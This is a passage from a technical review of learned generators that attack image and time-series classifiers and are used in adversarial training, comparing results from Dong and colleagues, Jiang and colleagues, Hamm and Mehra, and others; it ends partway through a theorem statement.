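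The entropy $H$ grows as the distribution spreads out. Without it, the best distribution would shrink to a single point, because an average over perturbations can't exceed the loss of the worst one. For one input value, the entropy is the average over $r$ of

$$\tfrac12r^2+\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)+\log\varepsilon.$$

The term $\log\sigma$ rewards a wide spread, and the next term penalises draws that bunch up at the limit of the budget.

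With Dong and colleagues' weight of $\lambda=0.01$, this reward is probably very small. Their formula sums the entropies of all the input values, and at a budget of 8/255 that sum cannot exceed about −8,500. But the entropies they plot lie between −30 and 0, so they seem to have averaged over the input values. In that case, halving the width of every distribution lowers the weighted reward by only 0.007. For comparison, the cross-entropy is 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of one half.

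EXP estimates the gradient from $k$ random draws and takes $T$ steps with the optimiser Adam, whose averaging parameters are both set to zero in the appendix. Adam then divides each gradient component by its own size, so every mean and spread moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, 0.3. EXP therefore closely resembles PGD, but takes its sign steps inside the tanh instead of clipping. Seven steps in one direction from $\mu=0$ bring $\mu$ to 2.1, where the tanh gives 97 per cent of the budget.

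The amortised version, EXP-AM, replaces the search with a generator that outputs the means and spreads for any image. It uses the same tanh formula and entropy term, and its training maximises the average objective over the training images. The third attacker, IMP-AM, is also a generator, but it has no formula for the distribution. It takes the image and 64 random numbers $z$ and outputs a perturbation directly, so the distribution can take shapes that independent draws for each input value cannot produce.

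Without a formula, IMP-AM can't compute its entropy. Dong and colleagues instead train another network, $q$, to recover the random numbers from the perturbation, and use the inequality

$$H(\delta)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\log q(z\mid\delta)\big]+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Recovering $z$ is possible only if different random numbers lead to different perturbations, so rewarding the right-hand side discourages the generator from ignoring its noise.

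Sharing a network saves much computation. During adversarial training, EXP takes seven steps with five draws each, which requires 35 forward and backward passes through the classifier per image, while PGD requires seven. Compared with an epoch using PGD, an epoch using EXP takes nearly five times as long, and an epoch using either generator takes a little over half as long.

EXP and EXP-AM can produce the same distributions and pursue the same objective. Any weakness of the tanh formula therefore affects both, and the difference between their results comes from sharing a network. Research on variational autoencoders separates error in the same way. The difference can include all three kinds of error.

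### A gap of nine points, or half a point

To measure the attacks, Dong and colleagues froze five classifiers and trained new generators against each. All five are WRN-28-10 networks, a wide 28-layer design with about 36.5 million parameters. One was trained normally, and the other four were trained adversarially with PGD, EXP, EXP-AM and IMP-AM respectively. For this test, EXP took 20 steps with ten draws each, or 200 passes per image, compared with 20 for PGD. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. Its last column gives the drop in accuracy caused by EXP-AM as a share of the drop caused by PGD.

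| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | EXP | EXP-AM | IMP-AM | EXP-AM's share of PGD's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.24 | 9.83 | 90 |
| PGD-trained | 86.91 | 50.03 | 49.97 | 50.46 | 50.36 | 99 |
| EXP-trained | 86.89 | 52.18 | 51.96 | 52.71 | 52.82 | 98 |
| EXP-AM-trained | 87.82 | 51.95 | 51.62 | 52.85 | 52.72 | 97 |
| IMP-AM-trained | 88.00 | 52.28 | 51.46 | 52.76 | 52.48 | 99 |

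EXP fooled the standard classifier on all 10,000 test images, while EXP-AM failed on 924. On the PGD-trained classifier, the two differed by only 49 images. IMP-AM also came closer to matching PGD on the PGD-trained classifier, where it achieved 99 per cent of PGD's drop, compared with about 90 per cent on the standard one.

In the table, EXP matched PGD on the standard classifier and slightly beat it on the other four, although it used ten times as many passes. EXP uses both the tanh formula and the entropy term, so neither can explain EXP-AM's nine-point shortfall. The EXP results also don't support the claim, made by one of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers, that the entropy-regularised attacker is weaker than PGD.

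Lack of precision is also an unlikely explanation, because EXP found a wide range of perturbations that work. Over 100 test images, perturbations drawn from its distribution against a standard classifier were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, while the longest perturbation the budget allows has a length of only 1.74. Perturbations would be about as far apart if a coin toss decided between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ for 63 per cent of the input values and the rest stayed fixed. A generator can therefore get many individual values wrong and still fool the classifier, so in its 924 failures the perturbation is probably wrong in a more basic way.

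### Two gradients as extra inputs

The generators in this experiment receive more than the image. They also receive the classifier's gradient at the original image and at the image after an FGSM step:

$$g_1=\nabla_xL(f(x),y),\qquad g_2=\nabla_xL\big(f(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)),y\big).$$

Dong and colleagues added these gradients because *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), an earlier study of generators in adversarial training, had found that a generator can perform poorly when given only the image. The attack therefore isn't semi-white-box, since each new image requires two forward and backward passes through the classifier, as well as the true label to compute the loss. The gradients also carry information about the label, so a missing label is less likely to explain the shortfall here than in Wang and Yu's width experiment.

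A generator that took the sign of $g_1$ would reproduce FGSM, so FGSM is a natural baseline. On the standard classifier, FGSM leaves 12.05 per cent of images correctly classified, so EXP-AM closes only 23 per cent of the accuracy gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD. On the PGD-trained classifier, FGSM leaves 58.30 per cent correctly classified, and EXP-AM closes 95 per cent of the gap.

By contrast, Wang and Yu's wide generator received only the image and achieved 12 per cent of PGD's drop on a PGD-trained classifier. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the size of the classifier, so the comparison is loose. But the extra gradients are the most plausible reason for the difference between 12 and 99 per cent, because they supply most of the image-specific pattern that a generator would otherwise have to compute from the image.

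Dong and colleagues did not test their generators without the gradients. They also did not test two-step PGD, which uses the same number of gradients as the generator. If the PGD-trained classifier still classified about 50 per cent of images correctly under two-step PGD, the generator would have learned little beyond how to combine its inputs.

### Why the shortfall shrinks on robust classifiers

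A robust classifier's loss is smoother, so two gradients should be more useful. Dong and colleagues measured this smoothness on 1,000 test images using the dominant eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which gives the curvature in the most curved direction. The eigenvalue averaged 1.83 for the standard classifier and 0.024 for the PGD-trained one, about 76 times less.

If the curvature stays the same across the budget, the most it can add to the loss is half the average eigenvalue times the squared length of the longest perturbation (about 3.02). That limit is 2.8 for the standard classifier and 0.04 for the PGD-trained one. With so little curvature, FGSM would be close to the best attack on the PGD-trained classifier.

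The curvature does not actually stay the same. If it did, FGSM would match PGD on the PGD-trained classifier, but it falls eight points short. The standard classifier's curvature also varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 6.37, so a few images with very high curvature may account for much of the average. Among the robust classifiers, a smoother loss did not go with a smaller gap between EXP-AM and EXP. The three classifiers trained with distributions had slightly lower average curvature than the PGD-trained one, yet EXP-AM trailed EXP by 0.75 to 1.30 points on them and by 0.49 on the PGD-trained one. These differences could be due to chance, because they are small and each generator seems to have been trained only once.

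Smoothness could also make the best-attack map easier to learn, because a small change to the image would then change the best perturbation less. This is an inference, since Dong and colleagues measured how the loss curves around an image, and the map could still change quickly from one image to another. Wang and Yu's result is evidence against a simple version of the idea, because their wide generator should have come much closer to PGD if a robust classifier's best-attack map were easy to learn from images. A better-supported explanation is that smoothness makes gradients more useful to a generator that receives them. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that gradients changed less between attack steps on an adversarially trained classifier than on an ordinary one.

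The size of the gradients may matter as well, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. An image that the classifier gets right with a probability of 0.999999 can have a gradient hundreds of thousands of times smaller than one with a probability of 0.6. This hardly affects PGD, which uses only the signs. According to the appendix, however, the generators take the gradients themselves as input, and a convolution may treat very small values as zero. Standard classifiers are often extremely confident, while PGD-trained ones rarely are, so this could explain why the generators fail on some images when attacking the standard classifier. Feeding them the signs instead would be an easy test.

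### Stronger attacks on the robust classifiers

Part of the difference between 90 and 99 per cent comes from using PGD with 20 steps as the benchmark. No attack can improve on it against the standard classifier, but stronger attacks lower the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy further. PGD with 100 steps lowers it to 49.40 per cent, and EXP-AM achieves 97 per cent of that drop. Dong and colleagues also measured accuracy by counting an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all six white-box attacks they tried. This gives 48.26 per cent, and EXP-AM achieves 94 per cent of that drop.

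AutoAttack would probably widen the shortfall further. Dong and colleagues did not run it on this classifier, but it lowered accuracy more than PGD did on two similar ones. On the PGD-trained classifier that Mądry and colleagues released, Dong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 45.33 per cent under PGD with 100 steps, and Croce and Hein measured 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack. Phan, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, trained a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18, with PGD. Its accuracy was 52.21 per cent under PGD with 200 steps and 49.00 per cent under AutoAttack.

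If AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' classifier to a similar amount below its accuracy under 100-step PGD, the classifier would still label 46 to 48 per cent of images correctly. EXP-AM's share of the drop would then be 90 to 94 per cent, and most of the apparent advantage over the standard classifier would disappear.

Using a weak attack as the benchmark can hide a generator's shortfall. A classifier trained with a defence called feature scattering correctly classified 70.85 per cent of images under 20-step PGD but only 36.64 per cent under AutoAttack. A generator that exactly matched PGD on this classifier would seem to have no shortfall, but it would reduce accuracy by only 36 per cent as much as AutoAttack does.

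The benchmark matters less for measuring how much an attack loses by sharing a network across images. EXP and EXP-AM both try to raise the cross-entropy, and on the PGD-trained classifier they end half a point apart. Part of AutoAttack's advantage comes from other losses, which neither of them uses. In an appendix plot, EXP's loss and accuracy on this classifier level off within a few steps and change little up to step 100, which suggests that EXP is close to the best it can do there. So stopping EXP too soon doesn't fully explain why the two results are so close, though both attacks could be stuck well below the true maximum.

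### The generator's limited capacity

Dong and colleagues suspect that the generators have too little capacity to find suitable perturbations for every image. They base this on the classifiers they trained rather than on attacks against frozen classifiers. The classifier trained with EXP kept 50.56 per cent accuracy under the strongest of the six attacks on each image, compared with 50.04 for EXP-AM and 49.81 for IMP-AM. EXP also led by 0.3 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and on a data set of house numbers.

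Such small differences are weak evidence about capacity. When the researchers combined their method with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, which version did better depended on a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. EXP led EXP-AM by 54.21 to 54.09 per cent at one value, and EXP-AM led by 50.78 to 49.05 per cent at the other. A generator too small to find good attacks should not produce the more robust classifier.

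Later tests don't settle which method trains the more robust classifier. Phan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with both. Under AutoAttack, the EXP-trained classifier had the higher accuracy, 45.80 per cent against 44.50, but under PGD with 200 steps the EXP-AM-trained one did better, with 46.10 per cent against 45.80. Both were less robust than the PGD-trained ResNet-18, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues had reported for their larger classifiers.

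Other changes in training can matter far more than the choice between EXP and EXP-AM. Dong and colleagues also trained a classifier with the method from *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, which produces a single perturbation per image instead of a distribution. They could not reproduce that study's results, so they used their own training settings, with the same classifier and generator architectures as for EXP-AM. Under PGD with 100 steps, this classifier kept 47.14 per cent accuracy, while the one trained with EXP-AM kept 51.26 per cent. With no change in the generator's size, the gap was 4.1 points, almost ten times the gap between the classifiers trained with EXP and EXP-AM under the same attack.

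The attacks on the frozen standard classifier are better evidence of a weakness in the generators, but they don't show that limited capacity is the cause. IMP-AM's distributions are more flexible than EXP-AM's, yet it was a slightly weaker attack, leaving 9.83 per cent of images correctly classified. This suggests that the form of the distribution isn't the bottleneck. Apart from the small entropy reward, the best distribution is a single perturbation, so a strong attack depends on how well the network can choose that perturbation for each image. Both generators make this choice with almost the same convolutional layers, so IMP-AM's result doesn't show whether those layers are too small.

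Judging by the sizes in the appendix, EXP-AM has about 13 million parameters, nearly twice as many as Wang and Yu's wide generator. But it has only eight convolutions in sequence, each with 3×3 filters, and it never shrinks the image. Each convolution widens the area that can affect an output pixel by one pixel on every side, so each output pixel depends directly on a window of 17×17 pixels in a 32×32 image. Information from outside the window can reach it only through the two gradients, which depend on the whole image.

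This may be a disadvantage against the standard classifier. If an attack could push an image towards either "bird" or "car", all parts of the perturbation should favour the same class, but this generator has no direct way to coordinate distant parts. Adding layers or shrinking the image inside the network would enlarge the window, but adding filters would not, so a test of width alone could miss a limit that a different architecture would remove.

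Dong and colleagues used only one generator size for each method, and they don't report the generators' results on training images or how the generators' attacks improved during training. The nine-point shortfall could therefore also come from training that stalled or stopped too early, or from poor generalisation to the test images.

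## Generators trained against a classifier that keeps changing

In adversarial training, the classifier changes after every batch of images, and the best-attack map changes with it. Write $w$ for the classifier's weights. Joint training of a classifier and a generator seeks

$$\min_w\,\max_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_w(x_i+G_\theta(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

For each batch, the generator perturbs the images. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ slightly to raise the loss on the perturbed images, and adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to lower it. PGD starts afresh for every image and uses the gradient of the current classifier, whereas the generator uses parameters trained mostly against earlier versions of the classifier.

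### How a generator falls behind

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy game in which training never converges. The classifier has one parameter, $w$, the generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and the loss is $w\theta$. At every step $w$ falls by $\eta\theta$ and $\theta$ rises by $\eta w$. From $w=1$ and $\theta=0$, the pair spirals outwards around the equilibrium at (0, 0), because each step multiplies $w^2+\theta^2$ by $1+\eta^2$. At the paper's step size of 0.0001, the path is almost a circle, since a full turn takes about 63,000 steps and widens it by only 0.03 per cent.

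The loss is negative for half of each turn, when the generator is helping the classifier, and averages zero over the whole turn. If $\theta$ has to stay between −1 and 1, an attacker who searched afresh at every step would choose 1 when $w$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, for an average loss of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, over the same turn. Against that attacker, the classifier could lower its loss only by moving $w$ towards zero, and training would settle there. The generator's single parameter can represent the best reply to any $w$, so its shortfall is entirely optimisation error, caused by following the classifier too slowly.

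Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, measured how quickly an attack on a real classifier stops working. They attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, retrained it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, attacked the new version, and so on. With a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the classifier got 6.7 per cent of images right under the first attack. After retraining, it got 98.9 per cent right under that attack but only 18.4 per cent under a fresh one. The second retraining restored accuracy under the second attack, but accuracy under the first fell to 9.6 per cent. It took 80 rounds to bring accuracy under a fresh FGSM attack to 86.9 per cent. A generator trained jointly with a classifier faces smaller changes, because one batch changes the classifier far less than retraining does, but it faces one at every step.

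### Three attackers with different inputs

In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2021, first version 2018), Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier jointly with each of three attackers. The classifier is WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network with about 46 million parameters. This study led Dong and colleagues to feed gradients to their generators.

The simplest of the three attackers receives only the image. The second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The third applies the second's network twice. It perturbs the image, computes the gradient at the perturbed image, passes both through the same network again, and adds the output to the first perturbation, keeping the total within the budget of 0.031. All three have eight sequential convolutions followed by a tanh. Judging by the layer sizes, each has roughly 1.6 million parameters.

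The table gives the resulting classifiers' accuracy in per cent. For the learned attackers, Jiang and colleagues trained each classifier five times and reported the worst result.

| Attacker used in training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Own attacker | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | 1,311 |
| Image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | 294 |
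| Image and one gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 49.68 | 618 |
| Two gradient steps | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 52.71 | 805 |

A classifier trained against an attacker whose only input was the image gained no protection against PGD. When the attacker also received one gradient, the resulting classifier outperformed one trained with PGD, and training took less than half as long.

The lead over PGD training is less certain than it appears in the table, because Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04 per cent from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that classifier themselves. They did train their own PGD baseline on CIFAR-100. Accuracy there under 20-step PGD was 23.75 per cent after PGD training, 28.67 per cent after training with the one-gradient attacker and 31.03 per cent after training with the two-step attacker. But Dong and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 results, and the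 classifier they trained with Jiang and colleagues' method was less robust under 100-step PGD than their PGD-trained one.

The learned attackers were strong against their own classifiers. The one-gradient attacker caused 95 per cent of the drop in accuracy that 100-step PGD caused, and the two-step attacker 98 per cent. Both beat 20-step PGD by about 1.5 points. These figures are from the end of training, when the classifier had almost stopped changing because Jiang and colleagues had cut its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 over the 100 epochs. They kept the attacker's at 0.001. The attackers may have lagged much further behind in the early epochs.

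### Stale knowledge or a weak generator

Two explanations could account for the failure of the image-only attacker. One is that what it learned about the classifier is out of date. A generator can in principle encode the weights of a frozen classifier, as the unrolled construction does. When the classifier keeps changing, what the generator has learned describes an earlier version, whereas a gradient supplied as an input comes from the current one. Jiang and colleagues make this point on a conference poster, writing that the image-only attacker "lacks the interaction with classifier *f*". The attacker does interact with the classifier during its own updates, but it has no current information about the classifier when it produces a perturbation.

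The other explanation is that an image-only generator of this design attacks even a fixed classifier poorly, because it is too small or too hard to train.

The classifier from image-only training is evidence for staleness because it was close to an ordinary, undefended one. Its accuracy without an attack was 94.53 per cent. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues also tested classifiers on PGD images made for a separate, normally trained network. Another normally trained classifier got 5.60 per cent of them right, one trained with an image-only attacker got 25.95 per cent, and a PGD-trained one got 84.73 per cent. Wang and Yu's wide image-only generator nearly matched PGD against a frozen, normally trained classifier, so a comparable generator with time to catch up should have fooled the classifier from image-only training on most images.

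An attacker that takes only the image as input can also work in joint training. Training against Wang and Yu's attacker, which was updated five times per batch, produced a classifier at least as robust to ten-step PGD as their PGD-trained one.

But staleness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As the classifier's learning rate fell, the image-only attacker had many epochs to catch up, yet the classifier still ended without protection. Image-only generators are also weak against robust classifiers that are frozen. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, trained AdvGAN, a 2018 generator that receives only the image, against two frozen CIFAR-10 classifiers. AdvGAN lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.42 to 10.89 per cent, but the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 87.25 to 84.98 per cent. PGD with 100 steps lowered the latter to 45.29 per cent, so AdvGAN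 achieved only about 5 per cent of PGD's drop, in line with Wang and Yu's result.

The two explanations may therefore apply at different stages of training. While the classifier is still easy to fool, the generator's main problem is keeping up with it. Once the classifier has some robustness, the generator would be weak even if it had kept up. An experimenter could measure the two effects by freezing the classifier at several points in joint training and continuing to train the generator. The attack's improvement would show how far the generator had fallen behind, and any remaining gap to PGD would have other causes. Jiang and colleagues did not run this test.

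### An attack network that receives the label

The image-only attacker also lacks the true label, which a gradient of the loss partly reveals. Hamm and Mehra's attack network receives the image and the label but no gradient. It has three fully connected hidden layers of 300 units each, or about 0.65 million parameters for MNIST. Hamm and Mehra trained a new attack network against each finished classifier and compared it with FGSM. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for an ordinary classifier and for the one produced after 80 rounds of FGSM and retraining. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the budgets here are half of theirs.

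| Budget | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, network | Hardened, FGSM | Hardened, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.4 | 30.3 | 88.3 | 21.4 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 11.3 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.0 |

A generator can thus beat a single gradient step by a wide margin without receiving a gradient when it attacks. Hamm and Mehra conclude that network attacks are a different class from gradient-based ones. A simpler reading is that the hardened classifier had learned to make the gradient at the unaltered image a poor guide for an attack. The attack network had trained on gradients computed at attacked images, and PGD uses such gradients too. Hamm and Mehra did not run PGD, so their experiment does not show whether the network would beat an iterative attack.

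On CIFAR-10, the same design, with about 2 million parameters, was weaker than FGSM against an ordinary classifier. At the smallest budget, roughly 0.025, FGSM lowered accuracy from 77.8 to 23.4 per cent, while the attack network lowered it to 49.6 per cent, about half the drop. At the largest budget, roughly 0.04, the network's drop was 77 per cent of FGSM's.

Hamm and Mehra also trained the two networks jointly, in two ways. One was the plain alternation of small steps described above. In the other, the classifier took the generator's next step into account. If the generator is about to move $\theta$ by $\gamma\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, the classifier's weights affect the loss both directly and through that move. Differentiating through both paths gives the same update as minimising

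$$L(w,\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\Big\|^2.$$

The second term penalises the classifier when the generator could easily improve. In the toy game, $\partial L/\partial\theta$ is $w$, so the penalty is $\gamma w^2/2$ and pulls $w$ towards zero. With $\gamma=1$, the value Hamm and Mehra used, the pair spirals inwards and after one turn is at about 3 per cent of its original distance from the equilibrium.

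On MNIST, the penalty made little difference to accuracy under newly trained attack networks at the three smaller budgets. At the largest budget, 0.20, the classifier trained with the penalty kept 63.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 10.3 per cent for the one trained without it. The penalty also raised accuracy under FGSM at that budget from 66.6 to 92.1 per cent, although neither classifier had trained on FGSM images.

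On CIFAR-10, the penalty had almost no effect, and joint training protected the classifier against other attack networks but added very little robustness to gradient attacks. Depending on the budget, the classifier trained with the penalty kept 73 to 76 per cent accuracy under attack networks and 23 to 27 per cent under FGSM, compared with 18 to 23 per cent under FGSM for the ordinary classifier. This resembles the failure of Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker, but a missing label cannot be the reason here. Staleness also cannot explain why the attack networks in the test were so much weaker than FGSM, because they were trained after the classifier was finished.

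The network's size is a possible reason, though Hamm and Mehra tested only one size. Its last hidden layer has 300 units, so before the budget is applied, every perturbation of the 3,072 input values is a weighted sum of 300 learned patterns plus a constant pattern. Another possible reason is that they switched off a random half of the hidden units at each training step.

### When the attacker receives gradients

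An attacker that needs the classifier's gradient for every image is a white-box attack with a learned update rule, like the generators of Dong and colleagues. The 95 and 98 per cent of PGD's drop therefore measure how much a learned rule can do with one or two gradients. They are not evidence that a network could match PGD from the image alone.

This objection matters little for adversarial training, because the defender already has the classifier and the labels and cares about the robustness gained per hour of computation. By that measure, the fair comparison is with PGD given the same computing time. Judging by the epoch times, each of the ten PGD steps adds about 120 seconds to an epoch, so PGD could take about four steps in the time the one-gradient attacker needs and about six in the time the two-step attacker needs. Jiang and colleagues compared their attackers only with ten-step PGD.

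Feeding gradients to a jointly trained generator predates their study. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) gives its generator the gradient of each image and alternates between updating the generator and the classifier. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to the inputs and applies the generator repeatedly.

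Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, took the gradient-fed approach to its extreme with an attacker of only 120 parameters. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one attack step to the next, and it treats every pixel separately with the same weights. If $g_t$ is the pixel's gradient at step $t$ and $h_t$ a memory of ten numbers, then

$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(Ug_t+Wh_t),\qquad \delta_t=\tanh(Vh_t),$$

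where $\delta_t$ is the change to the pixel, which the attacker then clips to the budget. $U$ and $V$ hold ten weights each and $W$ holds 100. Xiong and Hsieh left out constant terms because these would keep pushing the image away from a maximum after the gradient had vanished.

They tested attackers on a VGG-16 classifier for CIFAR-10 that had been trained against PGD. Ten steps of PGD left 42.32 per cent of images correctly classified. Ten steps of the 120-parameter attacker left 41.07 per cent, and ten steps of Jang and colleagues' convolutional attacker, which has 500,944 parameters, left 43.55 per cent. With 40 steps, the small attacker left 40.70 per cent, about the same as 100-step PGD at 40.75. As AdvGNN also showed, a learned attacker needs hardly any capacity when it receives a fresh gradient from the classifier at each step. The small attacker stores almost nothing about a particular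 classifier, so it has little that can become outdated as the classifier changes.

Training with the small attacker also produced the most robust classifier. The VGG-16 classifier's lowest accuracy under five attacks was 42.89 per cent after training with the small attacker, 40.75 with PGD and 34.27 with the convolutional attacker. Xiong and Hsieh say the convolutional attacker's many parameters make joint training difficult. The two attackers also differ in their inputs and update rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a larger attacker can be worse both as an attack and for training a classifier.

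### Slim attackers and unstable training

Jiang and colleagues believe the opposite, that extra parameters make the attacker easier to train, as researchers conjecture for neural networks in general. They varied the resolution at which the attacker works, but did not vary the width to test this belief.

Jiang and colleagues' "slim" attacker shrinks the image early and enlarges it again at the end. This mainly saves computation. Judging by the layer sizes, the slim attacker has about 1.4 million parameters, not many fewer than the full one. With one gradient as an extra input, it cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds, but training became less stable. Jiang and colleagues suspect that shrinking the image discards information. Feeding the original inputs directly to the last layer as well stabilised training, but the classifiers were still less robust than those trained with the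 full attacker.

The table from their appendix gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with slim attackers, in per cent.

| Slim attacker used in training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 94.41 | 28.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Image and one gradient | 85.31 | 57.44 | 53.02 | 42.72 |
| Two gradient steps | 75.36 | 60.19 | 46.12 | 40.82 |

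The image-only attacker failed again, so its failure is unlikely to be peculiar to the full design. Training was unstable, and the two-step attacker, despite having more information, produced a less robust classifier than the one-gradient attacker, reversing the earlier order. Accuracy without an attack fell by ten points.

PGD alone would give a misleading picture of these classifiers' robustness. The classifier trained with the one-gradient slim attacker kept 53.02 per cent accuracy under PGD, against 51.17 for the one trained with the full attacker, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack it kept only 42.72 per cent, against 53.5. On CIFAR-100, the classifier trained with the one-gradient slim attacker was slightly more accurate under 20-step PGD (27.37 per cent) than under a single FGSM step (26.58 per cent). An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single step unless the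 classifier's gradients are misleading. Joint training may have taught the classifier to distort the gradients its attacker received instead of becoming robust.

Jiang and colleagues also attribute the image-only attacker's failure to severe instability, and say that feeding the attacker both the image and the gradient stabilises training. Such instability is compatible with staleness, since an attacker that lags behind the classifier can keep circling, as in the toy game. But they publish no curves of the attacker's strength during training, so we can't tell whether it oscillated or was weak throughout.

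### Joint training without gradient inputs

Baytaş and Deb avoided gradient inputs by changing the objective. Their generator turns random noise into perturbations without receiving the image. It learns to push the classifier's internal representations of attacked images away from those of clean ones, while the classifier learns to keep the two close. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 94.17 per cent accuracy without an attack and 57.50 per cent under 20-step PGD, so a generator with no information about the current classifier can be somewhat useful in joint training.

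Robustness is much lower under stronger attacks, however. Accuracy fell to 48.62 per cent with 100 PGD steps and to 27.54 per cent under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. A PGD-trained classifier scored 45.29 and 46.54 per cent under the same attacks. Baytaş and Deb report that the extra term in the classifier's objective significantly improved robustness, so the generator accounts for only part of the gain.

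In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to keep their generator from depending on any particular classifier weights. At the start of each epoch, they gave the classifier new random weights and froze it until the next epoch. After ten epochs, they froze the generator and used its perturbations to train the final classifier. The generator can't become outdated as the final classifier changes, but it never trains against that classifier. Training the generator for longer could make the final classifier worse.

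Adding the generator to two standard ways of varying training images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under PGD from 33.58 to 51.17 per cent. The evaluation is doubtful, though, because Wang and colleagues report that a PGD-trained classifier kept 68.00 per cent accuracy under PGD but only 48.95 per cent under FGSM, which should be the weaker attack.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also returns to label inputs. It describes jointly trained generators that receive the input and its label and output a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation. For regression data, they receive the target value too, which Haldar and Song's regression generator did not receive. The 2025 generators do not receive the classifier's gradient, so they still need frequent updates as the classifier changes.

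## Generators for time series: an error bound, imitation and repeated passes

A time series of 150 readings is a much smaller input than a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, so a generator has fewer values to get right. In *GENADA* (August 2026), Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues trained generators to attack frozen time-series classifiers and compared them with FGSM and iFGSM. They also state a theorem about how far a trained generator can fall short of the best attack.

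The experiments used three data sets from a public archive, each with two classes. GunPoint records the hand movements of actors who either draw a gun or point a finger. PowerCons records a household's electricity use on days in the warm or cold season, and Strawberry contains spectra of fruit purees that are either pure strawberry or not. The training sets are small, with 50 series for GunPoint, 180 for PowerCons and 613 for Strawberry. The test sets contain 150, 180 and 370 series, respectively.

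For each data set, Baronov and colleagues attacked three classifiers: an LSTM, which reads the series one value at a time; ResCNN, a convolutional network; and PatchTST, a transformer that cuts the series into patches. The generators used one of these three designs, a recurrent network with attention (RNNA) or a state-space model for long sequences (S4). The perturbation budget was 0.3 to 0.4 after normalisation. If the data were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, each reading could change by up to about a third of a standard deviation, compared with about an eighth under the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

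Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, had already trained generators on 42 data sets from the same archive. Their generators also received a gradient as input, and some produced adversarial examples for series outside the training set. The researchers did not run an iterative attack for comparison, so their results do not show whether the generators fall short of one.

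### Training through the frozen classifier

In the direct version, the generator receives the series without its label and outputs the perturbation $\varepsilon\tanh(G_\theta(x))$. Training minimises the classifier's loss for the opposite class, $-\log(1-p)$, instead of maximising its loss for the true class, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the true class.

Both objectives push $p$ down, but they weight the training series differently. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the true class has size $p$ for the first objective, the opposite-class loss, and $1-p$ for the second. A series that the classifier still gets right with $p=0.99$ therefore counts 99 times as much under the opposite-class loss as under the second objective, and 99 times less once the attack has brought $p$ down to 0.01. This keeps training from focusing on series that already fool the classifier,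 which is a weakness of training on average cross-entropy.

After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading moves by the full budget. They cannot train with the sign function because its slope is zero. The replacement also lets the perturbation jump between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, which a continuous generator cannot do.

### An error bound with a missing term

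The theorem concerns the average shortfall against the best attack. Write $F_x(\delta)$ for the loss on series $x$ after perturbation $\delta$, $\delta^*_x$ for the best perturbation within the budget, and $J(\theta)$ for the average of $F_x(G_\theta(x))$ over all series. Baronov and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Smoothness: the gradient of $F_x$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $\delta$.
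- Uniform approximation: some parameters $\theta^*$ bring the generator within $\eta$ of $\delta^*_x$ for every series.
- The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition: for some $\mu>0$ and every $\theta$, $\tfrac12\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta))$.

If training ends at parameters $\theta$ where the gradient of $J$ has length at most $g$, the theorem states that

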